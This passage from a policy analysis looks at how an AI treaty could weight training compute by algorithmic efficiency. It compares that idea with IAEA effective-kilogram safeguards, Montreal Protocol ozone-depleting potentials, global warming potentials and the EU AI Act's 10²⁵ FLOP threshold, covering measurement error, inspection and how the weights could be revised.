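| Effective compute if reasoning multiplies what came before | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²³ |

Adding gives the right answer for the large model, because the weight came from a similar case, but overstates the small one about 45-fold. Even multiplying may overstate the small model, since Ho suspects that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as weak as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

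In two studies, multiplying the gains from individual improvements overstated their combined gain nearly threefold. The individual gains reported by Gundlach and colleagues multiply to 21.7-fold, but the improvements together were worth 7.9-fold. Patel and Han found gains of 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from model recipes, which multiply to 44-fold. With both changes together, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

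A treaty could avoid this by measuring the whole recipe, from raw data to finished model, and giving it one weight, as the illustrative definition does. That works as long as one developer carries out the whole recipe. If another company refines the model, the recipe changes and someone has to test the combination again, because the new weight can't be calculated from the old ones.

A training trigger applies to one model at a time, so the parties would have less need to add effective compute across separate models. Two stores with half an effective kilogram each hold as much as one store with a full effective kilogram, but two models trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 10²⁵. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a related point about AI systems that do research: no number of first-year computer science students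 would do better work than a leading AI researcher.

### How rough a weight can be

The nuclear weightings are rough too, and safeguards have used them for more than fifty years. One significant quantity ranges from 1 to about 23 effective kilograms, depending on the material. This spread is about as large as the 25-fold uncertainty in an AI run's effective compute after three years, so it would be unfair to reject effective compute just because it is inaccurate.

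A rough factor can also be much better than none. If the true factor after three years is between 6 and 147 and the parties use 23, their error will be at most about 6.4-fold. If they use a raw count and leave the limit unchanged, the error will be between 6-fold and 147-fold. But lowering the raw limit would achieve as much as a factor that depends only on the date, so this is a good argument for updating the limit but gives little reason to measure anybody's training method.

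Measuring individual methods is worthwhile only if the measurement error is smaller than the differences between developers. Mertens and colleagues found that those differences can be large. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Within a single company, after adjusting for release date, the model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th.

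These differences matter mostly for smaller models, though. Among the most capable models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. A test accurate to within a factor of three would improve on a raw count of compute for small, efficient models. But if the leading developers' methods differ only twofold, the test could easily rank those developers in the wrong order. The case for a weight is strongest well below the frontier, where a treaty is least likely to set its limit unless it aims to be as strict as Scher's draft.

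The acceptable error in a weight depends on what happens when the limit is crossed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, a threefold error is equivalent to setting the limit eight months too early or too late, which seems tolerable if the result is some extra testing or a delayed licence. A 25-fold error is equivalent to two years and would cover much of the hundredfold gap between licensing and prohibition in the drafts by Miotti and by Aguirre. No government is likely to accept a ban based on a measure with that much error.

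Coarse classes would absorb some of the smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. If each class spans a factor of three, about six of the smallest improvements would move a method up one class, while one of the largest would move it up about two.

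Errors in the effective kilogram are also easier for inspectors to allow for because they stay the same. If the formula gave uranium enriched to 20% too little weight in 1971, it underweights it by the same proportion today. An algorithmic efficiency factor can be right when the parties sign and badly wrong three years later, without anyone knowing by how much.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

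More data on released models probably won't resolve this, because developers choose their methods and their compute together. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for efficiency estimates at several scales. Patel and Han's design, which combines every recipe with every dataset, is a good starting point, but it would have to be much larger.

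Researchers could take ten complete training recipes, including some from leading companies, and train a model with each at 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also train models with the reference method at those four levels and at 10²⁵ FLOP, so that the reference method could match the largest models from recipes up to ten times as efficient. At the 2024 price of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, these runs would cost roughly $16 million. Repeating each run to measure the noise would multiply the cost, but a group of governments could afford it.

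A single weight would be good enough for licensing if the results passed these tests:

- The factor measured at 10²¹ FLOP predicts the factor at 10²⁴ to within about threefold.
- Loss, general benchmarks and tests of dangerous skills give factors within about threefold of one another.
- The same reasoning training multiplies effective compute by a similar amount in small and large models.
- The differences between the leading companies' recipes are larger than the measurement error.

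On present evidence, the first test would probably succeed for ordinary transformers and the second would fail for specialised models. The third is hard to judge because almost nobody has published the necessary data. If only the third failed, the parties could lower the raw limit instead of weighting.

Even a fully successful conversion factor would apply only to methods that already exist. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a new design can perform no better than the old one in small runs, or even worse, and still be far better in large ones. An inspector who tested the successor to the transformer in a small trial might give it a weight of one, and the error would show up only in a full-sized run that the treaty had allowed without a licence.

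## Whether inspectors could measure the quantity and check its weight

Even if governments agreed on an efficiency factor for every known training method, inspectors would still have to find out how many operations a developer had used and which method it had followed. A nuclear inspector can do the equivalent for a cylinder of uranium with scales, a radiation detector and a small sample. For an AI model, counting the operations looks feasible, but establishing their weight, which depends on the training method, is much harder.

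### Measuring a cylinder of uranium

Enrichment plants handle uranium as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is solid at room temperature and becomes a gas when warmed. Suppose a plant declares a steel cylinder containing 2,200 kg of the compound, with the uranium enriched to 4.5%. Uranium makes up 67.6% of the compound's weight, so the cylinder holds about 1,487 kg of uranium, or 3.0 effective kilograms.

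IAEA inspectors weigh the cylinder by having it lifted on a hoist with a load cell attached. The load deforms a gauge inside the cell and changes the gauge's electrical resistance, which the instrument converts into kilograms. The inspectors then subtract the weight of the empty cylinder.

Inspectors measure the enrichment from outside the cylinder. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with a characteristic energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts, and a detector held against the cylinder counts them. The uranium compound inside absorbs nearly all the gamma rays that start more than about 1.5 cm deep, so the count depends on the share of uranium-235 in the surface layer, not on how full the cylinder is. The steel wall also absorbs some of the rays, so the inspectors measure its thickness with ultrasound and correct for it. An error of 0.1 mm in the thickness changes the measured enrichment by about 1% of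 its value. The count usually takes two to five minutes.

For a more accurate result, inspectors take a sample of 5 to 10 grams and send it to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria or to a partner laboratory. A mass spectrometer turns the uranium into charged particles, separates them by mass and measures the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. Chemists can also find the uranium content by converting the sample into an oxide of known composition and weighing it.

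The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the errors that a typical laboratory or inspector should be able to achieve under normal conditions. These are the values for low-enriched uranium hexafluoride:

| Measurement | Target uncertainty | Added uncertainty from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, by load cell | 0.07% | none |
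| Enrichment, by hand-held gamma detector | 6.7% | none |
| Enrichment, by cooled germanium gamma detector | 2.7% | none |
| Enrichment, by mass spectrometry | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Uranium content, by weighing an oxide | 0.07% | 0.05% |

Each figure is one standard deviation, as a percentage of the measured value, so about two thirds of results should fall within it. The effective kilogram squares the enrichment, which doubles that part of the error:

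error in effective kilograms ≈ √[(error in uranium weight)² + (2 × error in enrichment)²]

With the hand-held detector, the cylinder comes to 3.0 effective kilograms, give or take 0.4. The germanium detector reduces the error to 0.16, and laboratory analysis to less than 0.01.

The quick measurements can show that a substantial part of a cylinder's contents is missing. Inspectors need laboratory analysis to catch someone who removes a little at a time over a long period. They use it sparingly. In 2009 the IAEA carried out 1,983 inspections and analysed 539 samples this way.

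Some materials are much harder to measure. Dirty scrap is so uneven that sampling alone adds an error of 10%, and counting neutrons from plutonium in a waste drum gives an error of about 11%. But the IAEA can estimate these errors well, because it has more than 30 years of inspectors' measurements paired with the values states declared.

Inspectors can calculate the number of effective kilograms from the uranium's weight and enrichment, without knowing how the plant enriched it. Two plants with completely different centrifuges can produce identical uranium, and equal amounts of it will count as the same number of effective kilograms.

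### Counting the operations in a training run

An inspector can estimate training compute from the model or from the chips. Suppose a developer declares a model with 80 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (8 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developer also says that it used 5,000 H100 chips for 50 days. The calculation from hardware is

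training compute = chips × top speed × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips actually achieve. At 40% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit speed, the run comes to

5,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × (4.32 × 10⁶ seconds) × 0.4 ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The two estimates agree. This is some evidence that the declaration is true, because a developer who lied about the model's size would also have to falsify its chip records.

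Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware estimate. If the inspector knew only that it was between 30% and 50%, the estimate would range from 6.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the inspector could not tell whether the run had crossed a limit of 10²⁵. This error of 25% either way seems tolerable for a licensing rule, because training compute is growing fourfold a year and the error equals about two months of that growth.

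An inspector could do better by visiting during the run. To get through 18 trillion tokens in 50 days, the chips must process about 4.2 million tokens a second, or 15 billion an hour. If the inspector watched for an hour and saw roughly that number, the 40% would be a measurement instead of an assumption. And if the developer refused to cooperate, the chips and the running time would still set a ceiling, because 5,000 H100s can't perform more than 2.1 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in 50 days. (The ceiling would be about twice as high for 8-bit operations.)

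Published estimates of training compute have no equivalent of the IAEA's target values. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method of measurement, and because there is no treaty, no inspectorate has a record of declarations paired with independent measurements. The errors above are therefore illustrations rather than field results.

Undeclared operations would cause a much larger error. A developer might have trained the same model in a second data centre, or said that its chips were serving customers when they were training. The IAEA has a similar problem with undeclared plants, and measuring the declared ones more accurately doesn't solve it.

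Verification research in 2025 and 2026 has largely focused on how to measure the quantity of compute. Customer checks, on-chip monitoring, audits and monitored facilities are still only proposals. If they worked, an inspector would know where the chips were and how they had been used, which is nearly all a raw count requires.

### What the efficiency factor would take

An inspector cannot tell from the number of operations how well a developer used them. To calculate an efficiency factor, the inspector would need to know the training method, how well it performs, and how much compute the reference method needs to perform equally well. In a first-pass ranking of possible measures, Heim and Koessler rate training compute "high" for ease of measurement, external verification and resistance to circumvention, and effective compute "medium" on all three. They rate effective compute higher than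 training compute for tracking risk and for how rarely regulators would have to update it.

Testing a finished model is the closest equivalent to measuring a cylinder, and it can be fairly simple. The treaty authority could train one model with the reference method, using exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, and keep it as a standard. If a developer's model then predicted a sealed test text better than the standard did, its training must have used more than 10²⁵ effective FLOP. The inspector would not need to know the developer's method or even the number of operations used. At 2024 prices, the standard would cost about $7 million to train.

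Finding the actual factor would cost more. If the 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP run used a method nine times as efficient as the reference method, the authority would have to train a reference model with 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. That would cost about $54 million, so the authority would probably extrapolate from smaller runs instead.

### A licence comes before the measurement

The treaty was supposed to control whether anyone trained the model, and a test of the finished model comes after training. Nuclear inspectors also measure uranium after a plant has enriched it, but they have more time to act on the result. A state that diverted low-enriched uranium would need months to turn it into weapon components, so a measurement taken weeks later can still be useful. A developer could copy a model or start using it the day it is finished.

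Before the main run, a developer could forecast the model's loss by training models with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, plotting their loss, and extending the curve to the planned size. For a run of 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, these trials would add 1.3% to the total compute. Loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows, so the forecast has a reasonable chance of being right. Forecasts of particular abilities are less reliable, because scores on tests of those abilities can jump. Heim and Koessler considered forecasts of performance "still highly unreliable" in 2024.

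The authority would have to allow for that. Suppose the trials give a factor of 2, but the true factor at full size might be three times as high. To be safe, the authority would use a factor of 6 and require a licence above 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁴. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then have to apply for a licence, although the factor of 2 would put the run well below the limit.

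Inspectors could also measure the model while it trains. The developer would save a copy every few days, compare it with the authority's standard, and stop training if a copy reached that standard before the developer had a licence. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy similarly required tests partway through training.

This is probably the best answer to the timing problem, but it isn't fully reliable. Developers often train in smaller steps towards the end of a run, which can improve a model quickly, so a copy from the middle may look weaker than the finished model will be. Reasoning training comes later still. The authority would have to stop runs before they reached the standard, and it would need experience to know how far short of it to stop them.

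### Commercial secrets and the special accounting area

A forecast based on the training method would require the developer to show that method to somebody. The method may be among the most valuable things a leading AI company owns, and inspectors could come from countries whose own companies would want it.

Even the factor alone reveals useful information. If a company with a factor of 3 learned that a competitor had a factor of 6, it would know that a twofold improvement existed and was worth looking for. Heim and Koessler worry that publishing such figures could intensify competition between developers. A raw count also carries some risk, since companies may want to hide the size of their models, but an inspector can count chips and hours without knowing a model's size.

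Nuclear companies have secrets too, and the IAEA's model agreement makes some allowance for them. Inspectors divide a plant into material balance areas, which are zones where they can establish how much nuclear material enters, leaves and remains. For each area, the IAEA uses the equation

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions) − removals − closing stock

Suppose an area in a uranium fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg. During the year it receives 4,000 kg and sends out 3,950 kg, and at the end it holds 548 kg. The material unaccounted for is 2 kg. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.3% when it closes the accounts of such a plant, which is 12 kg on 4,000 kg, so a 2 kg difference is no cause for alarm.

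The boundaries of a material balance area usually depend on where inspectors can get good measurements. But under paragraph 46 of the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, a state can request a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Such an area "may be established", so the state isn't guaranteed to get one. If it does, inspectors can concentrate on what crosses the boundary without having to follow the material through the equipment inside. They still need a figure for the closing stock, which the operator might provide by emptying the equipment into containers that inspectors can weigh.

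The same idea would work quite well for counting operations. Inspectors could draw the boundary around a data centre, count the chips, and monitor when and how hard they ran, without reading any code.

The material balance equation would not work for the efficiency factor. It can reveal missing uranium because any uranium that enters a fuel plant must either leave or still be there. Efficiency has no such balance. The weight depends on the secret method used in the run. An inspector at the boundary could record every chip, hour and token that went in, and the record would be the same for a brilliant method and a mediocre one.

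A sealed trial might get round this. The authority and the developer would set up a machine that both trusted, and the developer would load its method and data. The machine would train a model using 10²¹ FLOP, test it, report only the loss and then erase everything. If the reference method needed 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach the same loss, the factor would be 6, and no inspector would have seen the developer's method. The authority could keep even the factor confidential and announce only whether the planned run needed a licence.

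The developer would then have to prove that the main run used the method from the trial. It could file a digital fingerprint of its code and data, a short string that changes if anyone alters either, and inspectors could compare it with the fingerprint of what ran. But engineers fix faults and adjust settings during long runs, and each change would produce a new fingerprint. Somebody would have to decide which changes were harmless, and would probably have to look at the code to do so.

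Inspectors could instead read the code on the developer's premises and leave without a copy. This also has a nuclear precedent. Under the United States' safeguards agreement, if the government asks, the IAEA must be prepared to examine particularly sensitive design information on US premises without taking it away. That protects a thick set of engineering drawings fairly well, but it would protect a training method less well because an inspector might remember the important part.

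### Default weights for methods nobody has tested

A developer would also have a reason to make its method look inefficient, because a factor of 3 allows it three times as many operations as a factor of 9 before it needs a licence. The developer also controls much of the evidence about the method's efficiency. Plant operators may be tempted to understate enrichment too, but the inspector can take a sample and measure it independently.

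The authority could depend less on developers by keeping a register of published methods. It would itself train models of several sizes with each method and publish a weight for anyone using that method to look up. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $700,000 at 2024 prices, so the register would be affordable. Secrecy would not be a problem for these methods, and developers could not influence the weights by deliberately performing badly in a test.

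The register would also serve as a ranking of training methods, which developers everywhere could use to choose the best one. This might slightly speed up the growth of capabilities, which the treaty is meant to slow.

Inspectors would still have to check that a developer who claimed to use a registered method was really using it and had not improved it. This would mean proving that a large body of code contains no improvements to the method, which is harder than confirming that it contains a particular one.

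Methods that aren't on the register could get a high default weight, like the 27 in the illustrative treaty definition. The table shows the effect under a limit of 10²⁵ effective FLOP.

| Developer's method | True factor | Weight applied | FLOP allowed without a licence | Effective compute this really allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the register | 3 | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Secret, but tested | 9 | 9 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
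| Secret and untested | 9 | 27 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Secret and untested | 60 | 27 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

A developer whose secret method has a factor of 9 would have to decide whether tripling its allowance was worth the risk of the test leaking. A developer with a factor of 60 would be better off saying nothing and accepting the default, which would let it use more than twice the intended limit.

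The default must therefore be at least the factor for the best method anyone might be hiding. Nobody knows that factor, and estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that a cautious authority might choose a default of 100 within a few years of signing. Anyone using an untested method would then need a licence above 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

A high default is still the most practical of these replies, because inspectors can apply it without learning anything about the method. But it means giving up on measuring efficiency. The leading companies have the most valuable secrets, so they are the most likely to refuse a test and take the default. For a company that does so, a limit of 10²⁵ effective FLOP with a default weight of 27 would be a raw limit of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which inspectors would check by counting operations.

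## Who may change the weights once a treaty is in force

The default weight of 27 would not stay high enough for long. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, ordinary methods would reach a factor of 27 three years after signing and 81 a year later, but a secret method would still have a weight of 27. The parties would have to raise the default and add a class for better methods about once a year. Each change would cut the compute allowed without a licence.

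Nuclear safeguards offer little practice at this. The physics behind paragraph 104 does not change, and its weights have stayed the same since 1971.

### What the nuclear agreements allow

The IAEA's model agreement does have ways to change its numbers, and they differ in who has to agree.

| What changes | Who decides | Does the state have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption limits | The Board of Governors, for all states at once | No, but the Board may only raise them |
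| Inspection ceilings | The IAEA and the state, once the Board finds the change reasonable | Yes |
| Detailed procedures | The IAEA and the state, without amending the agreement | Yes |
| The list of nuclear materials | The Board | Yes, if its agreement is already in force |
| The effective-kilogram weights | The IAEA and the state, by amending the agreement | Yes |

The Board can change only the exemption limits on its own, and only to loosen the rules. Any change that gives a state new duties needs that state's consent.

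Paragraph 104 is in Part II of the model agreement, which sets out procedures. The model agreement allows a simplified procedure for amending Part II, but the IAEA and the state must still both agree, and the IAEA would have to repeat this with each of the roughly 180 states that have such an agreement. Suppose the IAEA wanted to correct the weight of uranium-233 so that a pure kilogram counted as 2.8 effective kilograms instead of one. If only the exporting state had accepted the correction, a 400-gram shipment would count as 1.1 effective kilograms there and 0.4 in the importing state, and only the exporter would have to notify the IAEA.

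Changes made state by state can take decades. The Board approved the stricter small quantities protocol in 2005, and 15 states still had the old one in 2024.

The detailed procedures for carrying out an agreement are in technical documents called "subsidiary arrangements". These are easier to change than the agreement itself, and the IAEA used them to introduce the 1992 rule on early design information. Iran accepted that rule in 2003, then announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old, later deadline. The IAEA held that Iran could not do this on its own. When Iran disclosed in September 2009 that it was building an enrichment plant at Fordow, Iran and the IAEA disagreed about whether it should have reported the plant earlier.

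If the weights for effective compute were set in a similar technical document, governments would not have to ratify every revision. But a government that disliked a revision could deny that it applied, as Iran did.

### Neptunium and americium

The IAEA's Statute lets the Board add to the list of special fissionable materials (quoted in Shea 1999, *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty*). The list omits neptunium-237 and americium-241, which reactors produce and which a designer could in principle use in a bomb. The bare critical mass of neptunium-237 is about 60 kg, not much more than uranium-235's 47.5 kg. A tonne of separated neptunium would therefore be about sixteen critical masses but count as zero effective kilograms.

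In April 1999, WISE International's *Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste* reported a warning from Albright, a non-proliferation analyst, that a state without nuclear weapons could separate and stockpile both elements without international inspection and still comply fully with its safeguards obligations.

The Board could have declared neptunium and americium special fissionable material, but that would have achieved little in the short term. Under paragraph 112 of the model agreement, a declaration would have applied to a state with an existing agreement only once that state accepted it. Paragraph 104 also has no factor for either element, so they would have become nuclear material with no weight in effective kilograms until someone amended that paragraph.

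Later in 1999 the Board chose a separate and mostly voluntary scheme. The IAEA wrote to 39 states asking for information about their stocks, exports and separation of neptunium and americium, and for a commitment to report every year. Inspectors can also check that a reprocessing plant runs as its operator says, which helps show that it isn't separating neptunium without declaring it. The Board considered neptunium a much lower risk than uranium or plutonium, and thought americium posed practically no risk at the time.

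That judgement seems reasonable for materials that few plants separate, since reprocessing plants have usually sent both elements out with the waste. The same approach would work poorly for AI training methods, because new ones appear all the time and the best may spread within months.

The illustrative AI treaty gives an unlisted method a high weight until somebody tests it, whereas under paragraph 104 an unlisted element counts for nothing until every state has agreed otherwise. The high default can't cover gains that come after training, so the parties would need a separate scheme for those.

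### Why significant quantities have not changed

The IAEA could change its significant quantities more easily than almost any other number in safeguards, because they are planning values that do not appear in the agreements. Yet they have stayed the same for more than four decades despite persistent criticism.

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine produced the Natural Resources Defense Council's (NRDC's) estimates of how much material a bomb needs. NRDC's *Technical Realities Confronting Transition to a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* uses them to argue for an eightfold cut in the IAEA's significant quantities, from 8 kg to 1 kg for plutonium and from 25 kg to about 3 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

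| Material for a one-kiloton explosion | Low skill | Medium skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade plutonium | 3 kg | 1.5 kg | 1 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 8 kg | 4 kg | 2.5 kg |

These figures have some outside support. NRDC cites a 1956 British test that produced three kilotons from a 2 kg plutonium core, and a Russian device with almost 1 kg of plutonium and a planned yield of 0.3 kilotons. The proposed cut assumes a skilled designer who would accept a small explosion, though even one kiloton could kill tens of thousands of people. A first-time bomb-maker would probably want more material.

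Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko returned to the question in 2016, in an article whose title includes the phrase "time for a closer look". Moore, who cites them, explained in December 2025 why the values are so hard to change. He estimates that if the IAEA cut the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so its member states would have to argue about who pays.

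The cost might rise by less than that. Suppose a store holds 200 identical cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and inspectors want a 90% chance of noticing if somebody has emptied enough cans to obtain a significant quantity. The number they must check is roughly

cans to check = total cans × (1 − 0.1^(1/d))

where d is the number of cans a thief would have to empty. With a significant quantity of 8 kg, d is 4 and the inspectors check 88 cans. At 4 kg, d is 2 and they check 137, which is 56% more. At 1 kg, the thief needs only half a can, so inspectors would have to check about 180 cans and measure each one accurately enough to notice that half was missing.

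Plants that handle plutonium in bulk are a harder problem. NRDC puts the output of a large reprocessing plant at six to seven tonnes of plutonium a year. An accounting error of 1% would be 60 to 70 kg, or about eight significant quantities at the present value and more than sixty at the proposed one. The IAEA would plainly be unable to meet the new goal by accounting alone, and the states that own such plants would have little reason to welcome the change.

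Raising an AI treaty's weights would create the same pressure. More runs would need licences, so the authority would need more staff and computers. The governments that paid for them would also have companies that had to apply for licences, so the authority might put off raising a weight even if it had full legal power to do so.

### Ozone-depleting potentials

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its weights, called ozone-depleting potentials, compare each chemical with CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used widely in refrigeration and foam:

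ozone-depleting potential = ozone destroyed by 1 kg of the chemical ÷ ozone destroyed by 1 kg of CFC-11

Each country multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by its potential and adds up the results within each group of similar chemicals. Halon-1301 and halon-1211, two gases used in fire extinguishers, have potentials of 10 and 3. A country that made 100 tonnes of each would have a total of

(100 × 10) + (100 × 3) = 1,300 weighted tonnes

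The parties set the values, with advice from a scientific panel that reports at least every four years. They try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months after the official notice, without ratification.

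This power is much stronger than any the IAEA's Board has over effective kilograms. The parties have used the procedure repeatedly since 1990 to bring forward the dates for ending production, but they have been much less interested in correcting the weights. Later scientific assessments put halon-1301 at about 16, but the treaty still lists it at 10.

The error does little harm because each limit is a percentage of a country's past production, or baseline, which the treaty calculates with the same weights. If the country above once made 200 tonnes of each halon, its baseline was 2,600 weighted tonnes and it has cut production by half. With a weight of 16, its baseline would be 3,800 and its present total 1,900, which is still half. Once the limit reaches zero, the weights make no difference.

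An AI treaty with a fixed trigger of 10²⁵ effective FLOP would have no baseline to cancel an error in the weights. If a weight were too low by a factor of 1.6, a run could be up to 1.6 times as large as the parties intended without reaching the trigger.

The procedure also covers only chemicals already on the list. To add one, the parties have to amend the treaty, and the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. They did this in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced many ozone-destroying gases but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration weighted each gas by its ozone-depleting potential and calculated that nitrous oxide had become the most important ozone-depleting emission from human activity. The Montreal Protocol still doesn't control it, probably because it comes largely from fertilised soil, and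 controlling it would mean regulating how farmers grow food.

### Global warming potentials

Climate agreements need a common unit because countries emit several greenhouse gases. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide, kilogram for kilogram, but most of it is gone from the air within a couple of decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. The weight therefore depends on how many years one counts:

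global warming potential = heat trapped by 1 kg of the gas over a set period ÷ heat trapped by 1 kg of carbon dioxide over the same period

Multiplying tonnes of gas by this number gives tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, publishes the values, and the parties decide which set to use. They never agreed on a general voting rule, so in practice they need consensus.

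The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for fixed periods. It converted each gas to carbon dioxide equivalent using a weight called its global warming potential. Under Article 5, a revised weight applies only to periods the parties agree on afterward. The parties counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2008 to 2012 and as 25 from 2013 to 2020. For reports under the Paris Agreement, they moved to 28. All three values are based on warming over 100 years. In the IPCC report that gives 28, the 20-year value is 84.

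The effect depends on what a country emits. The table compares two invented countries. The farming country emits 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1.5 million tonnes of methane, and the industrial country emits 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane.

| Weight of methane | Farming country, million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Industrial country, million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent |
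|---|---|---|
| 21 | 61.5 | 642 |
| 25 | 67.5 | 650 |
| 28 | 72 | 656 |
| 84 (over 20 years) | 156 | 768 |

Raising methane's weight from 21 to 28 adds 17% to the farming country's total and 2% to the industrial country's. Calculating the weight over 20 years instead of 100 adds far more than any of the scientific corrections did.

The main dispute is over how many years of warming to count, and science can't settle it. People who worry about warming in the next few decades prefer 20 years, which New York State adopted in its 2019 climate law. Others reply that a 20-year period would draw effort away from carbon dioxide, which determines how warm the planet eventually gets. Some farming groups want a different formula, based on whether methane emissions are rising or falling. They point out that a herd of constant size keeps roughly the same amount of methane in the air, so it adds little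 further warming.

Fixing the values for a whole period lets governments plan, and it does little harm when the weight given to methane rises by a third over about twenty years, but training methods may improve by more than that in four months.

### The European Commission's power to change its threshold

The EU's AI Act comes closest to what an AI treaty would need. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency.

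A delegated act is a rule that the Commission writes under a power given to it by an EU law. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months. If neither objects, the new threshold applies across the EU without a vote in any national parliament.

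The article does not specify which way the threshold should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but most of the pressure has been to raise it. Both sides can fairly say they want the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

In April, Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and described a conflict between keeping up with the technology and giving companies predictable rules.

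In July the EU's legislators also kept the figure unchanged. The AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 51 shows no amendment from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), so companies can now face penalties that depend partly on this figure.

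A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold. The panel met on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold.

A single authority with a clear mandate and no need for a treaty vote has not changed its figure in more than two years, which suggests that the power to revise a number does not ensure that anyone will revise it. The figure may still be defensible, since the Act allows exceptions for individual models above or below it.

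### A formula, a committee or a vote

The next table shows how far training methods would move while each system made a change, assuming that efficiency triples every year.

| Number to change | Time before a change applies | Growth in efficiency meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act threshold | 3 to 6 months after the Commission adopts it | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| Ozone-depleting potentials | About a year, including six months' notice before the meeting | 3 times |
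| Global warming potentials under Kyoto | Up to a full period of 5 or 8 years | 243 or 6,561 times |
| Effective-kilogram weights | Whenever each state agrees | No upper limit |

On these figures, the ozone procedure is about the slowest that would work for an AI treaty, and even then the weights would be out of date by a factor of three.

The parties could avoid waiting by agreeing on a formula in advance. Every January, for example, the authority might train models with the best published method, measure how much less compute that method needed than the previous year's best, and raise the default weight by the same proportion. Governments would accept the formula before anyone knew which country would be ahead when it applied. After that, no government could hold up a revision because its companies were benefiting from the old weights. But any mistake in the formula would recur every year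 until the parties amended the treaty. If the test measured general knowledge and the important progress was in biology, the default weight would rise too slowly.

A committee of experts could respond to surprises. If a design published in March needed a tenth of the compute, the committee could give it a weight in April, while a formula would not be updated until January. The committee could also look at confidential results that rival governments would never show each other. But experts can narrow a question only as far as the evidence allows. The IPCC can tell governments how much heat methane traps over 20 years or 100, but not which period to care about. Serious estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold a year to about sixtyfold, so an AI committee would have so much freedom that it would in effect be setting the limit, and governments would fight over who sat on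 it.

Requiring every state to consent is the slowest option, but a government that never agreed to a stricter rule can leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the treaty survived because it had nearly 190 other parties. An AI treaty could hardly survive the loss of the United States or China. Both would have a veto in practice whatever the voting rule was, and it may be better to write that veto into the treaty than to outvote one of them and risk its withdrawal. But an outdated weight always helps the country with the best methods, so the country with the most to lose from a revision is also the one whose departure would most damage the treaty.

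These options can be combined. The parties could agree on a yearly formula, let a committee depart from it by up to a factor of three, and give governments three months to block the result. Silence would count as consent, as it does for the EU's delegated acts. This seems more promising than a yearly vote, because a government would have to object openly instead of letting the talks drag on. It is unclear whether the United States and China would accept it.

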